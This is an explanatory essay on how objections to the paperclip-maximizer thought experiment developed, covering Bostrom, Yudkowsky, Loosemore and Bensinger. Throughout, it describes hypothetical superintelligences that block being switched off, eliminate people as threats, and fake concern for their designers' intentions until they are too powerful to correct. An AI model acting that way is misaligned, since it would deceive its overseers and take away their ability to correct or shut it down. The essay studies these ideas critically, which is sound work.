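# How the objection to the paperclip maximizer changed, from "it would know what we meant" to "no one would build it"

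## The paperclip story and the questions it raises

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Its only final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up turning the Earth, people included, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence use the story to argue that a machine could do enormous harm without hatred, rebellion or any other motive familiar from films.

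Many readers find the story hard to believe, but for different reasons. An early objection was that such a clever machine would understand what its designers had wanted. Richard Loosemore's essay "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence" made this objection the centre of a long exchange. A later objection, best known from the psychologist Steven Pinker, was that no one would build such a machine. The two sound alike and people often answer them the same way, but the first is about the machine and the second is mostly about the people who would have to make it.

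### The story as Bostrom told it

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom told the story in two short passages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The first is in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from human ones. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might have the service of humanity as its highest goal and feel no urge to revolt, but it might equally have some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and resist with all its might any attempt to change it. The second passage gives a cause. A "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine then converts first the Earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not say what the mistake was. Anyone who wants to judge how likely the accident is has to assume one, and much of the later argument depends on what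 people assume.

Why would the machine not notice the mistake and correct itself? In the same paper, Bostrom argued that an agent judges its options by what they would do for the goals it has now. If its top goal is to make paperclips, and changing that goal would make paperclips less likely, it has a reason to leave the goal alone. He limited the argument to systems with an explicit goal structure and one clearly identifiable top goal, and he doubted that people are like that. He also recommended that designers build superintelligence this way, because the same stability would keep a machine friendly if it started out friendly.

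Bostrom returned to the example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). When Salon interviewed him about the book that summer, he went through the machine's reasoning step by step. It would make sure nobody could switch it off, since a machine that is off makes fewer paperclips. It might get rid of people early because they could pose a threat. It would also look for raw material, and human bodies contain usable atoms. Every step follows from the goal of making more paperclips, and none requires disliking people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gives the best-known summary of the point in *Paperclip maximizer*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you".

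The book treats the paperclip case as an example of "infrastructure profusion", Bostrom's term for a failure in which a system pursuing some goal harms people by turning most resources into infrastructure. Limiting the goal does not obviously limit the harm. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion post on that part of the book, gives a variant in which the goal is only ten paperclips. Once the machine has apparently made ten, it gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, so it keeps building.

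Bostrom used a separate category, "perverse instantiation", for machines that satisfy the letter of a goal in a way nobody intended. His example for Salon was a machine with the goal of making people smile, which paralyses their facial muscles into the right shape. The words of that goal obviously don't capture what the designers wanted. The paperclip case differs in a way that matters for the objections, because the machine produces exactly what its goal describes and the trouble is that it has no other goal.

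Both cases also depend on how powerful the machine is. According to a summary of the book published in August 2014 by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom expected plenty of harmless failures too, but thought that even a minor error in the goals of a machine with a decisive advantage over every other intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

Angela Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports Bostrom's complaint that people picture a hostile organisation programming software to conquer the world. The danger he had in mind requires no evil motive in the machine or its makers. *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, explains that paperclips were chosen because they carry little emotional weight, unlike a cure for cancer, and calls a paperclip maximizer very unlikely to be built. The example illustrates a goal that nobody would endorse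 on reflection, least of all the programmers, and was not meant as a forecast. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions a subtler case, in which the machine creates a world that people might now call desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

It is unclear who thought of the example first. The LessWrong entry credits Yudkowsky, whose March 2003 post to the Extropians mailing list mentioned an intelligence devoted to making paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer, but he must have written it some time before.

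### Final goals, utility functions and the orthogonality thesis

A woman takes the train to work, works to earn money, and spends some of the money on piano lessons for her daughter, because she wants her daughter to be happy. Her daughter's happiness is a final goal, which she wants for its own sake. The train, the job and the money are instrumental goals, which she would drop if they stopped helping. Mining ore is likewise an instrumental goal for the paperclip maximizer, whose final goal is to make paperclips.

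A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as possible. Someone looking for a flat uses a rough one if she gives ten points for a garden, takes off one point for every minute of commuting, and rents the flat with the highest total. Yudkowsky's version for the paperclip maximizer counts the paperclips and the time each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. For *n* paperclips, where *t*₁ is the number of seconds the first one lasts, *t*₂ the second, and so on, it comes to

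U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

The machine cannot be certain what its actions will lead to, so it weights each possible total by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected U. Suppose one plan is sure to yield a million paperclips, and another has a one per cent chance of yielding a billion that last equally long and otherwise yields none. The machine takes the second plan, because its expected yield is ten million. The calculation leaves out whatever that plan does to the neighbours. A flat-hunter whose points favour a flat beside a motorway will add a line for noise, but the machine has no reason to make a similar correction, because it judges every proposed change to its rule by the rule as it stands.

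Critics and defenders fight most over the third idea, the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks the reader to picture intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles, so that a position on one leaves the position on the other open. For example, locksmiths and burglars can both be good at picking locks, so watching someone pick a lock well does not tell you which of the two he is.

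The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence". Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be superb at planning, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill.

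Bostrom himself states some of the thesis's limits. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one liked. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he says that a goal like paperclips would be easier to build in than human-like values.

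In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. If people can work out which plan yields the most paperclips when they are paid to, he argues, a machine could do the same and act on the answer without being paid. The weak form of the thesis is only that at least one possible design would produce such a machine. The strong form adds that the machine need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of some truth about itself.

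The main question is whether any mind that knew right from wrong would be motivated to act on that knowledge. Anyone who believes this will expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to see that paperclips are pointless and stop making them. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral knowledge does motivate, because a machine might plan flawlessly while lacking a faculty needed to fully understand moral facts.

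### Installed and learned goals

This leaves open where a machine's goal comes from. An installed goal is one that programmers explicitly write into a system, as someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. A learned goal forms through training on examples or feedback, without anyone writing it down. Similarly, a dog that sometimes gets scraps at dinner will learn to beg, even if nobody in the family decided to teach it.

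Bostrom's 2003 paper describes an explicit top goal and programmers who make a mistake, so it is most naturally read as being about an installed goal. By 2014 he thought that installing human values by hand was hopeless. The philosopher Steve Petersen explains Bostrom's reason in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so programmers would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

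Petersen then points out that paperclips are not much better defined. Do staples count? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it snaps at the first use? If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, a machine that used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it would defeat its own purpose. Petersen thinks a maximizer with that definition would be considerably less threatening. So "maximize paperclips" names a goal that someone would still have to specify, and how dangerous the machine is depends on the details.

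The alternative is to have the machine learn its goal. In one of the proposals that Petersen describes, programmers install a general standard, and the machine learns the rest by estimating how likely each possible utility function is to be the right one by that standard. Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a reward signal and learns to do whatever brings more of it. In Petersen's version of the paperclip story, the reward arrives whenever a camera shows a big pile of paperclips, so the machine may learn to look at photographs of paperclips, a goal that no programmer wrote down or would have wanted.

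Petersen's own conclusion is hopeful. He argues that learning a final goal means reasoning about what to pursue, in order to make one's goals and beliefs fit together, and that ethics could influence such reasoning. This is an unusual challenge to the orthogonality thesis because he accepts Bostrom's premise that a machine must learn any complex goal, but questions whether a machine that learns its goals could end up with just any goal.

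The paperclip story has two readings. *Squiggle Maximizer* says many people took it to be about a machine with explicit instructions to make paperclips. In that reading the humans gave the machine the wrong goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the humans gave the machine some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from the outside. Bostrom's wording in 2003 fits the first reading better. The distinction doesn't exactly match the one between installed and learned goals, since people can also choose the wrong feedback to train a system on. But the second reading moves the accident from the humans' choice of goal to the machine's internal processes, so one can no longer ask why anybody would have chosen such a goal.

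### Four questions that run together

After hearing about the paperclips and the smiles, the journalist from Salon thought the doom Bostrom described seemed "kind of dumb". He asked why machines so much smarter than us wouldn't understand what we meant instead of taking us at our word, and why they couldn't draw on everything people have learned to help us prosper. He was raising three reasonable but separate doubts about whether the machine was intelligent, whether it would misunderstand us, and whether it would harm us if it understood. Bostrom's remark to Chen that the danger comes from an agent that "lacks common sense" doesn't help separate them, because it could mean either that the machine fails to see what people want or that it sees this and carries on anyway.

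It is worth pulling four questions apart, since a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the next.

Whether the machine would know what its designers meant depends on its knowledge of people. Bostrom was relying on such knowledge as early as 2003, when he suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out the "real intention" behind their request, though he added that the choice of its top goal still mattered enormously. The inference version of the objection says that a superintelligence would work out what its designers meant, so they could simply tell it to do what they meant.

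Would a superintelligence that knew what we meant act on that knowledge? People often know what was meant and don't act accordingly. A tax lawyer, for example, may know exactly what Parliament intended by a clause and still advise her client on how to get round it. Whether a superintelligence could do the same depends on how it works inside. In the incoherence version of the objection, Loosemore argues that a machine that knowingly defeats the purpose of its own goal is too incoherent to be dangerous.

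Would people build it and give it power? This question is about companies, engineers and governments rather than the machine. The orthogonality thesis does not settle it, as Yudkowsky says outright, because the thesis is only about which machines are possible, not which ones anybody would want. Building the machine and giving it power are separate decisions, since a firm could build it and then test it for years before letting it run anything. According to the never-built version of the objection, competent people would not build such a machine, or would not give it power without testing it first.

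The story also raises the question of whether a paperclip maximizer would be intelligent. By Bostrom's narrow definition it would be, if it planned well enough. Some philosophers prefer a more demanding definition, which also requires an intelligent agent to have reasonable ends, and everyday usage often fits that definition. According to the stupidity version of the objection, a system that pursues one goal regardless of all else does not count as intelligent.

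## The objection as first stated, 2006 to 2013

In 2006, the researcher Bill Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that was both brilliant and stupid. Their argument was about smiling faces, but critics of the paperclip maximizer have made versions of Hibbard's complaint ever since.

### Smiley faces across the galaxy

Yudkowsky's example begins with a neural network, a program that learns to sort things by adjusting itself to examples. Programmers train it on pictures of human faces until it can tell smiles from frowns. They then build a much more capable machine whose goal is to produce as much as possible of whatever the network classifies as a smile. Yudkowsky asked whether the network would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a powerful enough machine could get far more "smiles" out of a kilogram of matter by making molecule-sized smileys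 than by making people happy, and the galaxy might end up covered in them.

Hibbard replied that this combined two assumptions that don't fit together. The machine has to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, and so unintelligent that it can't tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore, who quotes the exchange at length in an article for IEET, thought Hibbard was exactly right. (The passage he quotes from Yudkowsky carries the date 2008, two years after Hibbard's reply, but the argument had been going on since 2006.)

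The complaint isn't decisive, because the machine has two ways of recognising a face: the network that supplies its goal, and everything it has since learned about the world. A machine that can assemble smileys from molecules presumably knows that they aren't people. The network may still classify them as smiles, because it only learned to separate one set of pictures from another, and what the machine learns later need not change that classification.

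Yudkowsky explained the problem with the network in 2011. Suppose it has learned from a million pictures, each labelled "happiness" or "not happiness". Many different rules would sort all million correctly but classify things that aren't in the pictures differently. If none of the pictures shows a molecular smiley, the programmers can't assume that the simplest rule will exclude every smiley the machine might design. Yudkowsky added that excluding them wouldn't help much, because the machine would then fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the matter allowed. Hibbard's complaint doesn't apply to that outcome, because the machine would be recognising faces correctly. The problem would be that a smiling face isn't the same thing as a happy person.

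In the example, the network learns from pictures what counts as a smile, without anyone writing the rule down. The programmers install the drive to produce smiles themselves, which Yudkowsky described as "hard-wired". They deliberately make a superintelligence produce whatever the network classifies as a smile, but they never choose smileys. They could remedy this by continuing to correct the network as the machine grows. Yudkowsky worried that they would see no need to, because the machine would appear to work well throughout its development and go wrong only once it was smarter than they were. Neither man could test this conjecture, because no superintelligence existed.

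Yudkowsky also thought people like Hibbard found the outcome so implausible because even good programmers slip into picturing an AI as a ghost in the machine, which reads its own code, spots the mistake and does what the programmer obviously intended. An AI would do this only if someone programmed it to. He agreed that having the machine check its code against the programmers' wishes was an extremely good idea, but people could get that wrong too. For example, a machine whose goal was to make its programmers as satisfied as possible with its code might do best by rewiring their brains.

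He was still telling the smiley story in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He cited Hume's law, the principle that nobody can derive what ought to happen from facts alone, and argued that more intelligence would not by itself rule out the smileys.

### The dopamine drip

The argument reached a wider public in 2012, when the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote "Moral Machines" for The New Yorker. Most of the article is about self-driving cars and robot soldiers, according to *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, a notice on LessWrong. (SI was the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.) But Marcus also briefly warned that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a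 chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. He compared such a computer to a genie that gives people what they asked for instead of what they really want.

Hibbard's kind of complaint is easier to make about the drip than about paperclips. If someone asks for pleasure and gets a drip, the machine seems to have misunderstood the word "pleasure", whereas nobody in Bostrom's story misunderstands "paperclip".

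The genie encourages the same complaint, because a genie interprets what it is told, and people naturally ask why a cleverer genie wouldn't interpret it better. Researchers who worried about superintelligence often had a different case in mind. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) discusses programming a machine's goal system to want what people want before the machine improves itself beyond their control, and warns that what people want is difficult to specify. In that account, the programmers have to get the goal right before any superintelligence exists to interpret it for them.

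### "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence"

Loosemore, of Wells College, attacked Marcus's example in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence" in late 2012. He argued that a machine that couldn't tell maximizing human pleasure from putting everyone on a drip would misunderstand much else. It might not realise that a million amps would fry its own circuits, or know which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat," he wrote. He added that a machine so confused about the world throughout its development "would never have become powerful in the first place".

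The comparison with the million amps is weaker than it looks. A machine that gets electricity wrong wrecks its own plans, so it must correct the mistake or fail. A mistake about human pleasure may not hinder the machine at all, because it harms only the people on the drip. One would therefore expect a machine on its way to power to correct the first mistake, but not necessarily the second.

Loosemore could answer that the machine needs to understand people in order to outwit them, which seems right. A machine that understands them that well is hardly confused about what they enjoy, so confusion can no longer explain why it sets up the drips. Either the machine has some other reason or the story makes no sense, and Loosemore argued the latter in the debate that followed.

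### What a superintelligence "has to know"

By 2013, people were debating two different arguments as if they were one. Rob Bensinger replied to the objection that year, chiefly by arguing that a machine could know what people meant without caring. He quoted Loosemore's essay and then a second passage, by a LessWrong commenter who used the name Jiro. Jiro wrote that a superintelligence "has to know" that you want paperclips without any killing, and that you can therefore program it to make them "in the way that I mean".

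Jiro was arguing about genies. The standing example was a genie that gets your mother out of a building by blowing the building up. Jiro thought that the comparison with AI failed, because a genie may be clueless and a superintelligence can't be. People could also quiz the machine about its plans and let it start only when they were satisfied with the answers. Written out in steps, this is the inference version of the objection:

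1. A superintelligence would know what its designers meant by an instruction.
2. If it knows what they meant, they can program it to do what they meant.
3. Designers who want paperclips do not mean that the machine should kill anyone to make them.
4. So they can prevent the disaster by programming the machine to do what they meant.

Another participant in the discussion gave a good argument for premise 1. Superintelligence is, roughly, the ability to build accurate models quickly. Whatever its goal, a machine would need to model people more than most things, if only to escape them. A superintelligence that couldn't understand ordinary human intentions would be like a superintelligent person who can't do fractions. He added that none of this helps when programmers set the goal. A machine built to stop cancer might come to fully understand that people wanted cancer cured so that they could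 live longer, and still stop it by wiping out humanity.

That leaves premise 2, where Jiro infers what the programmers can do from what the machine knows. When someone asked how this followed, Jiro answered that it wasn't hard, and that you could tell the machine to do what you meant to the best of its knowledge. The others objected that this was a sentence, not a program. A computer will follow a spoken instruction only if someone has already programmed it to follow such instructions and interpret them correctly.

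Using plain English still has some merit. One reader who sympathised with Loosemore compared how the two approaches might fail. A single mistake in a formal definition of happiness could lead to catastrophe, the reader argued, while a machine that interprets English about as well as a person does might at worst smother people with care, like the robots in the science fiction story "With Folded Hands". Bensinger doubted that going through language made anything safer, because it added another step that could go wrong.

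Someone else worried that a machine given orders in English would have a motive to misread them. If its score depends on its own opinion of what "make everyone happy" means, it could settle on a meaning that is easy to satisfy. The answer in the thread uses the same reasoning as Bostrom's argument that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal. The machine would judge a convenient misreading by the goal it has now, and the misreading does nothing to achieve that goal. If this is right, a goal of doing what people mean would be as stable as a goal of making paperclips, once somebody had managed to install it.

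### The machine that defeats its own purpose

Loosemore's argument offers no instructions for making a machine safe. He thought that the people telling these stories had described something that couldn't work. His incoherence version runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine in the story sincerely pursues the goal that its designers described, such as making people happy.
2. It nevertheless does something that plainly defeats that goal, over the protests of the people concerned, and sees nothing wrong.
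3. A machine that can't detect so glaring a contradiction in one area will make similar blunders in others.
4. A machine that makes such blunders could not outwit the human race.
5. So the machine in the story is not dangerous.

In 2013 Loosemore defended premise 3 by listing what the machine would have to overlook: people get some say in their own happiness, happiness comes in degrees, people may be unsure about it or change their minds, and they may not want too much of it. Human literature is full of such complications. He asked why anyone would expect a machine to fail this test "like a village idiot" and then excel at every other test, including dealing with people who try to switch it off. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that it could.

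*The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, a short post on LessWrong, responds to an online argument that reflects the same suspicion, that unintended goals would show an AI to be faulty and therefore harmless. It describes a factory owner who casually tells his foreman to improve efficiency while he is away, and later finds that the foreman has planned to take over the country and devote its economy to paperclips. The owner would rightly conclude that the foreman was an idiot and no threat to anyone. The post denies that the same conclusion follows for a programmed machine, but the example explains why premise 3 appeals to people, since a person who makes an error that large usually does have other things wrong with them.

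Premise 1 was more problematic. Loosemore imagined a machine that says its goal is a certain class of results, X, and designers who confirm that its code fits that description. One day the code recommends an action that violates every feature of X. He thought it obvious that the code would make the machine compare its plans with the description of X and, if they clashed, treat the code as defective and shut it down for adjustment.

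A commenter retold the story so that the machine had some other goal, Z, instead of X from the start, and the shocking action suited Z perfectly. Perhaps the machine lied about its goal, described it badly because it wasn't yet very clever, or left most of it out because a full description would have taken days. The commenter agreed that the action would be incoherent for a machine pursuing X, but called a machine pursuing Z "terrifyingly coherent".

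Loosemore replied that this made sense but was different from the scenario he was answering, which other people had proposed and in which the machine is sincere. He recalled Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI telling a radio audience about a superintelligence that puts people on a dopamine drip, and took him to mean one that honestly believes it is making them happy. Loosemore added that such a machine would not look for a way around the check, because the check was part of X and a machine that wanted X would want to check. The commenter answered that the hard part was giving the machine that goal.

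Loosemore had some grounds for his reading. A FAQ that Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI, which IEET's article quotes, describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that discovers unforeseen implications of its "decision criteria" and rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. If the machine really is benevolent, Loosemore is right that its reasoning has gone badly wrong, since it isn't benevolent to force people into jars. If "benevolence" is only the designers' name for the criteria, the machine is pursuing Z and making no mistake. The FAQ can be read either way, and the incoherence version of the objection works only against the first reading.

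Loosemore also argued that a machine this mad would have shown it long before becoming powerful. Another commenter answered with a robot that has to fetch a banana from behind some guards as quickly as possible. If it has no special abilities, it talks the guards into handing the banana over. If it has a teleportation device, it goes straight to the banana, and if it has a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. Its goal is the same in all three cases, so someone who had only seen it talk to guards would learn very little about what it would do with a cannon. The example shows that a weak machine can behave well and still have the wrong goal, which Loosemore's argument assumed was impossible. It doesn't prove that a bad goal would stay hidden, since testers might well think of trying the robot with a toy cannon first.

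Loosemore stood by the argument and later, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, dismissed all such scenarios as logically incoherent.

### Was the charge of stupidity there from the start?

Loosemore protested that people kept answering something he hadn't said. He denied ever arguing that a machine too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly would be too dumb to be dangerous, though he admitted that the difference between this and his actual argument was subtle. Even the sympathetic reader who favoured plain English thought he was recommending it, and he had to explain that he had only been dissecting other people's claims. LessWrong also collapsed comments whose scores fell to minus four or lower, which can't have helped. Loosemore complained that his were disappearing almost as fast as he wrote them.

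His protest is fair up to a point. The argument he disowned starts with a command that the machine doesn't understand, while his own starts with a goal that the machine is said to have already. He also never claimed that people could make a machine safe by telling it to be friendly, so explaining how hard that would be does not answer his argument.

But the essay's wording makes the rest of the protest hard to accept. In it he described a machine that "could not understand the difference" between pleasure and a drip, and inferred that a machine so confused would never have become powerful. He was arguing that the machine would be harmless because it was stupid, whatever exactly it had failed to understand. He repeated the argument in 2013, when he wrote that a machine blind to the subtleties of happiness is "in every operational sense of the term, not intelligent". Hibbard had called the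 smiley machine "unintelligent" in 2006.

The later charge that a paperclip maximizer would be stupid was therefore not new, but its meaning had changed. Loosemore predicted that the machine would lose to us, while the later charge can be a point about the word "intelligent". One LessWrong contributor described having the same conversation several times, in which he explains the paperclip machine and the other person objects that it wouldn't be truly intelligent. He asks who cares about definitions, and the other person grants that the machine could be very dangerous without being intelligent. Loosemore would not have granted this, because if his prediction is correct, the machine is harmless whatever we call it.

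### How the goal gets into the machine

Jiro's argument depends on programmers giving the machine the goal "do what I mean", which it then interprets using its knowledge of people. But they have to program the machine before it has that knowledge. The participant who compared superintelligence with doing fractions recognized this problem and suggested a solution. Programmers would first give the machine a modest goal, to build good models of everything it encounters without affecting anything, and have it ask for new goals after some years. By then it would understand a request to adopt whatever goals they would most want it to have.

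Yudkowsky objected that "affecting" is very hard to define. Talking to people or helping them changes them, so the programmers would still have to say which changes were acceptable. He also thought that letting the machine request web pages already gave it too much freedom. The proposer then limited the machine to listening in on internet traffic, and someone else suggested a large archive with no outside connection at all. Bensinger pointed out that a machine whose goal was to affect nothing might destroy itself, or might kill everyone once to be sure of changing nothing afterwards. The proposer still thought that "leave things alone" would be easier to define than human values, and he may have been right. His plan is the best form of the inference version because it doesn't require a young program to understand people, though somebody must still write one goal correctly in advance.

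Loosemore's argument assumes that the machine already has goal X and that the code matches the goal's description. It doesn't address how the goal got there. This is reasonable if he is only criticising a story that other people told. As an argument about real machines, though, it leaves out the step where his opponents expected the accident to happen.

Some sceptics thought both sides had the wrong picture of software. *Using computers to find a cure* denies that the distinction between what a genie is told and what is meant marks a real division in practice. This is despite the fact that a genie that does only what it is told sounds easier to make than a helpful one, since it is a worse product and would sell for less. A commenter on the genie discussion described how an engineer would maximize paperclips. She would write a function that counts clips in a simulated workshop with a supply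 of simulated wire, and have the software search for a way to bend the wire using as little electricity and expensive machinery as possible. The result would be a manufacturing plan that didn't involve the rest of the planet. He thought that making the dangerous machine would require adding a lot of imaginary technology to something useful, which would make it useless. His argument is close to the objection that no one would build the maximizer, which became popular years later.

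Neither Jiro nor Loosemore paid much attention to the learned half of the smiley example. In that half, X is human happiness, which the programmers had in mind when they labelled the pictures, and Z is whatever rule the network learned from them. Nobody wrote Z down, so a programmer could not have found the mistake by reading the code. Loosemore's check would need a description of happiness to compare the machine's plans with, and if the machine gets that description from the same network, the check will approve the smileys every time.

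## The first reply: knowing is not caring

In September 2013 Rob Bensinger answered Loosemore and Jiro with an essay. In its opening, the narrator summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. He rules out every explanation he can think of. The machine can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to do what he asked, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. It can't have hated him either, because nobody built it to hate. He concludes that the disaster was impossible and that the world is safe.

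### The explanation the narrator missed

The narrator overlooks the possibility that the machine understood him and had no interest in what he meant. In Bensinger's phrase, the genie knows but doesn't care. He thought people miss this because the genies in stories either trick people or bungle their wishes. A real wishing machine would follow a wish only as far as its own goals gave it a reason to.

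"Not caring" here means only that the designers' intentions play no part in how the machine ranks its options. Similarly, a chess player knows that her opponent wants to keep his queen and uses that knowledge to predict his moves, but she still takes the queen.

Such a machine could still be good at everything else. *Superintelligence 12* compares two mistakes with a satnav. If you type in the wrong address, it will guide you very efficiently to the wrong place, but if you wire it wrongly, it will probably not work at all. Loosemore expected a machine with a disastrous goal to blunder everywhere, like the badly wired satnav, while Bensinger was thinking of something more like the satnav with the wrong address.

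### No ghost to read the code

Yudkowsky had been making a related point for years. In his June 2008 blog post *Ghosts in the Machine*, he retold stories from people who had taught beginners to program. Some students added comments to their code asking the computer to put certain letters on the screen. When their tutor asked why, one said the computer couldn't otherwise understand what to do. Another student's program printed the total price of apples and carrots before calculating it, so it always printed zero. The student thought the computer should have seen the right order and rearranged the lines.

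These students imagined a ghost in the machine, an idea Yudkowsky later blamed for complaints like Hibbard's. He replied that the program is the AI, with no separate mind inside it. He was mainly addressing people who expected an AI to read its friendly instructions and delete them, and he asked where that decision would come from, if not from the code. The same question applies to anyone who expects a machine to correct a careless instruction.

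This doesn't mean that programmers must foresee everything the machine does. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the chess computer, which found better moves than its programmers could have. But it could do this because of how they had written its code. They couldn't have just typed "Make whatever chess moves you think are best" into a fast processor.

A commenter pointed out that the student with the carrots was asking for something reasonable. In some programming languages the lines can come in any order, because somebody designed the language so that the computer works out which calculation depends on which. A machine could likewise do what its programmers meant if somebody built it to, but the ghost argument does not show how hard that would be.

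### Three ways to make the machine safe

Bensinger compared three approaches. Programmers could write human preferences into the machine. They could program it to find out what people prefer and then bring that about. Or they could program it to follow the real meaning of instructions, tell it "Satisfy my preferences", and wait for it to become clever enough to work out what those are. Jiro was proposing the last, which looks like the least work because the machine does the difficult part.

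Bensinger doubted that making a machine understand what we mean would be less work than programming our values directly, since language might turn out to be even messier than values. You can't start by telling the machine to understand you, because it may not yet understand that instruction. Working out what people mean may involve thousands of separate problems, with no single procedure for getting from the state of someone's brain to what the person meant. A machine that could interpret any instruction would also have to interpret instructions about happiness and fairness, so its programmers might have to solve the problem of preferences along the way.

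Understanding the words wouldn't be enough, either. A babysitter asked to get the children to sleep by eight doesn't give them sleeping pills, because she cares about more than the request. Bensinger thought a machine without such concerns could follow instructions and still do great damage.

Most of these points are only possibilities, and Bensinger claimed only that teaching a machine language was neither easy nor obviously the right target. A critic in the discussion thought the difficulty didn't matter, because engineers would have to solve language anyway. A machine that couldn't hold a conversation wouldn't count as generally intelligent. Bensinger replied that intelligent aliens couldn't pass for humans either. The critic answered that a machine you can't talk to has limited uses, and that you can't tell it to stop. Besides, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be able to talk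 its way out of confinement, so he must have assumed it could talk.

The critic had the stronger practical argument, because people are unlikely to spend a fortune on a machine that can't take instructions. Bensinger replied to the point about confinement that Yudkowsky was referring to the finished machine, and that programmers have to start with a much less capable one.

### The seed and the superintelligence

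A seed AI is a limited program meant to improve itself into a superintelligence. Its programmers give it a goal when they don't fully understand human values, and the seed may understand those values even less. The superintelligence it becomes may understand them better than anyone, but it will still have the seed's goal and will use that understanding to pursue it. Jiro wanted to use what the superintelligence knows to decide how to program it. Bensinger objected, "Time doesn't work that way," because the programming has to happen before the superintelligence exists.

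Programmers might try to get round this by telling the seed to drop its original goal and become friendly as soon as it is clever enough to understand friendliness. But they would have to write that instruction in code as well, including the signs by which the seed should recognise friendliness. If one of the signs were slightly wrong, the seed would turn itself into something other than a friendly AI. The resulting superintelligence could predict that its programmers would wish they had written the signs differently, but it would have no reason to act on the prediction.

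Bensinger added that if programmers found code to make a machine care about their true intentions, and keep caring as it rewrote itself, they would already have solved the problem of friendliness. The critic disagreed, because a goal of understanding English and obeying one directive is much smaller than a complete account of what is good for people. He seems right that it is smaller, since you can ask a librarian for the third book on the top shelf without knowing what the book says. But you still have to point to the right shelf, and Bensinger's worry about the signs applies to that.

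Another commenter suggested shutting a superintelligence in a box, perhaps a cubic kilometre of hardware outside MIT, and asking it how to build a friendly machine. The first response was that a machine people could trust to answer this must already be friendly. An unfriendly one could predict what people would do with each possible design and give them whichever suited its own goal. The reply was that people could check the answer instead of trusting it. That works for some questions. If the machine gives the factors of an enormous number, anyone can multiply them to check. But to check a design for a friendly superintelligence, people would need much of the knowledge they were asking for. Still, the suggestion shows a limit to Bensinger's point about time, because a superintelligence that can't advise on its own seed could in principle advise on the next one.

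Bensinger gave separate reasons to expect programmers to get the goal wrong, which the seed argument alone doesn't show. Far more people were working on making machines intelligent than on making them friendly. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so short-sighted people have a motive to build it first. It is also easier than friendliness to improve by trial and error, because programmers can soon see whether a prediction was right, while nobody has an answer key for ethical dilemmas.

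He also thought that a nearly right goal could be as bad as a completely wrong one. IEET's summary of Bostrom's book quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone number. If you get nine digits out of ten right, you don't reach someone who is ninety per cent like the person you wanted. But if you get the last digit of a house number wrong, you may end up only a few doors away. The comparison assumes that human values are more like phone numbers than house numbers, and his point depends heavily on that assumption.

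### Bostrom's form of the reply

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants a seed AI to promote a human value, such as happiness, and looks for a utility function that captures it. His examples of perverse instantiation show how such attempts could fail. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they make happiness the goal instead, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

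In the passage that IEET quotes, Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But its final goal would still be our happiness, whatever the programmers had in mind when they wrote "the code that represents this goal". It would care about their intentions only where that helped it achieve the goal. For example, it might find out what they had meant so that it could pretend to care until it was too powerful for them to switch off or change.

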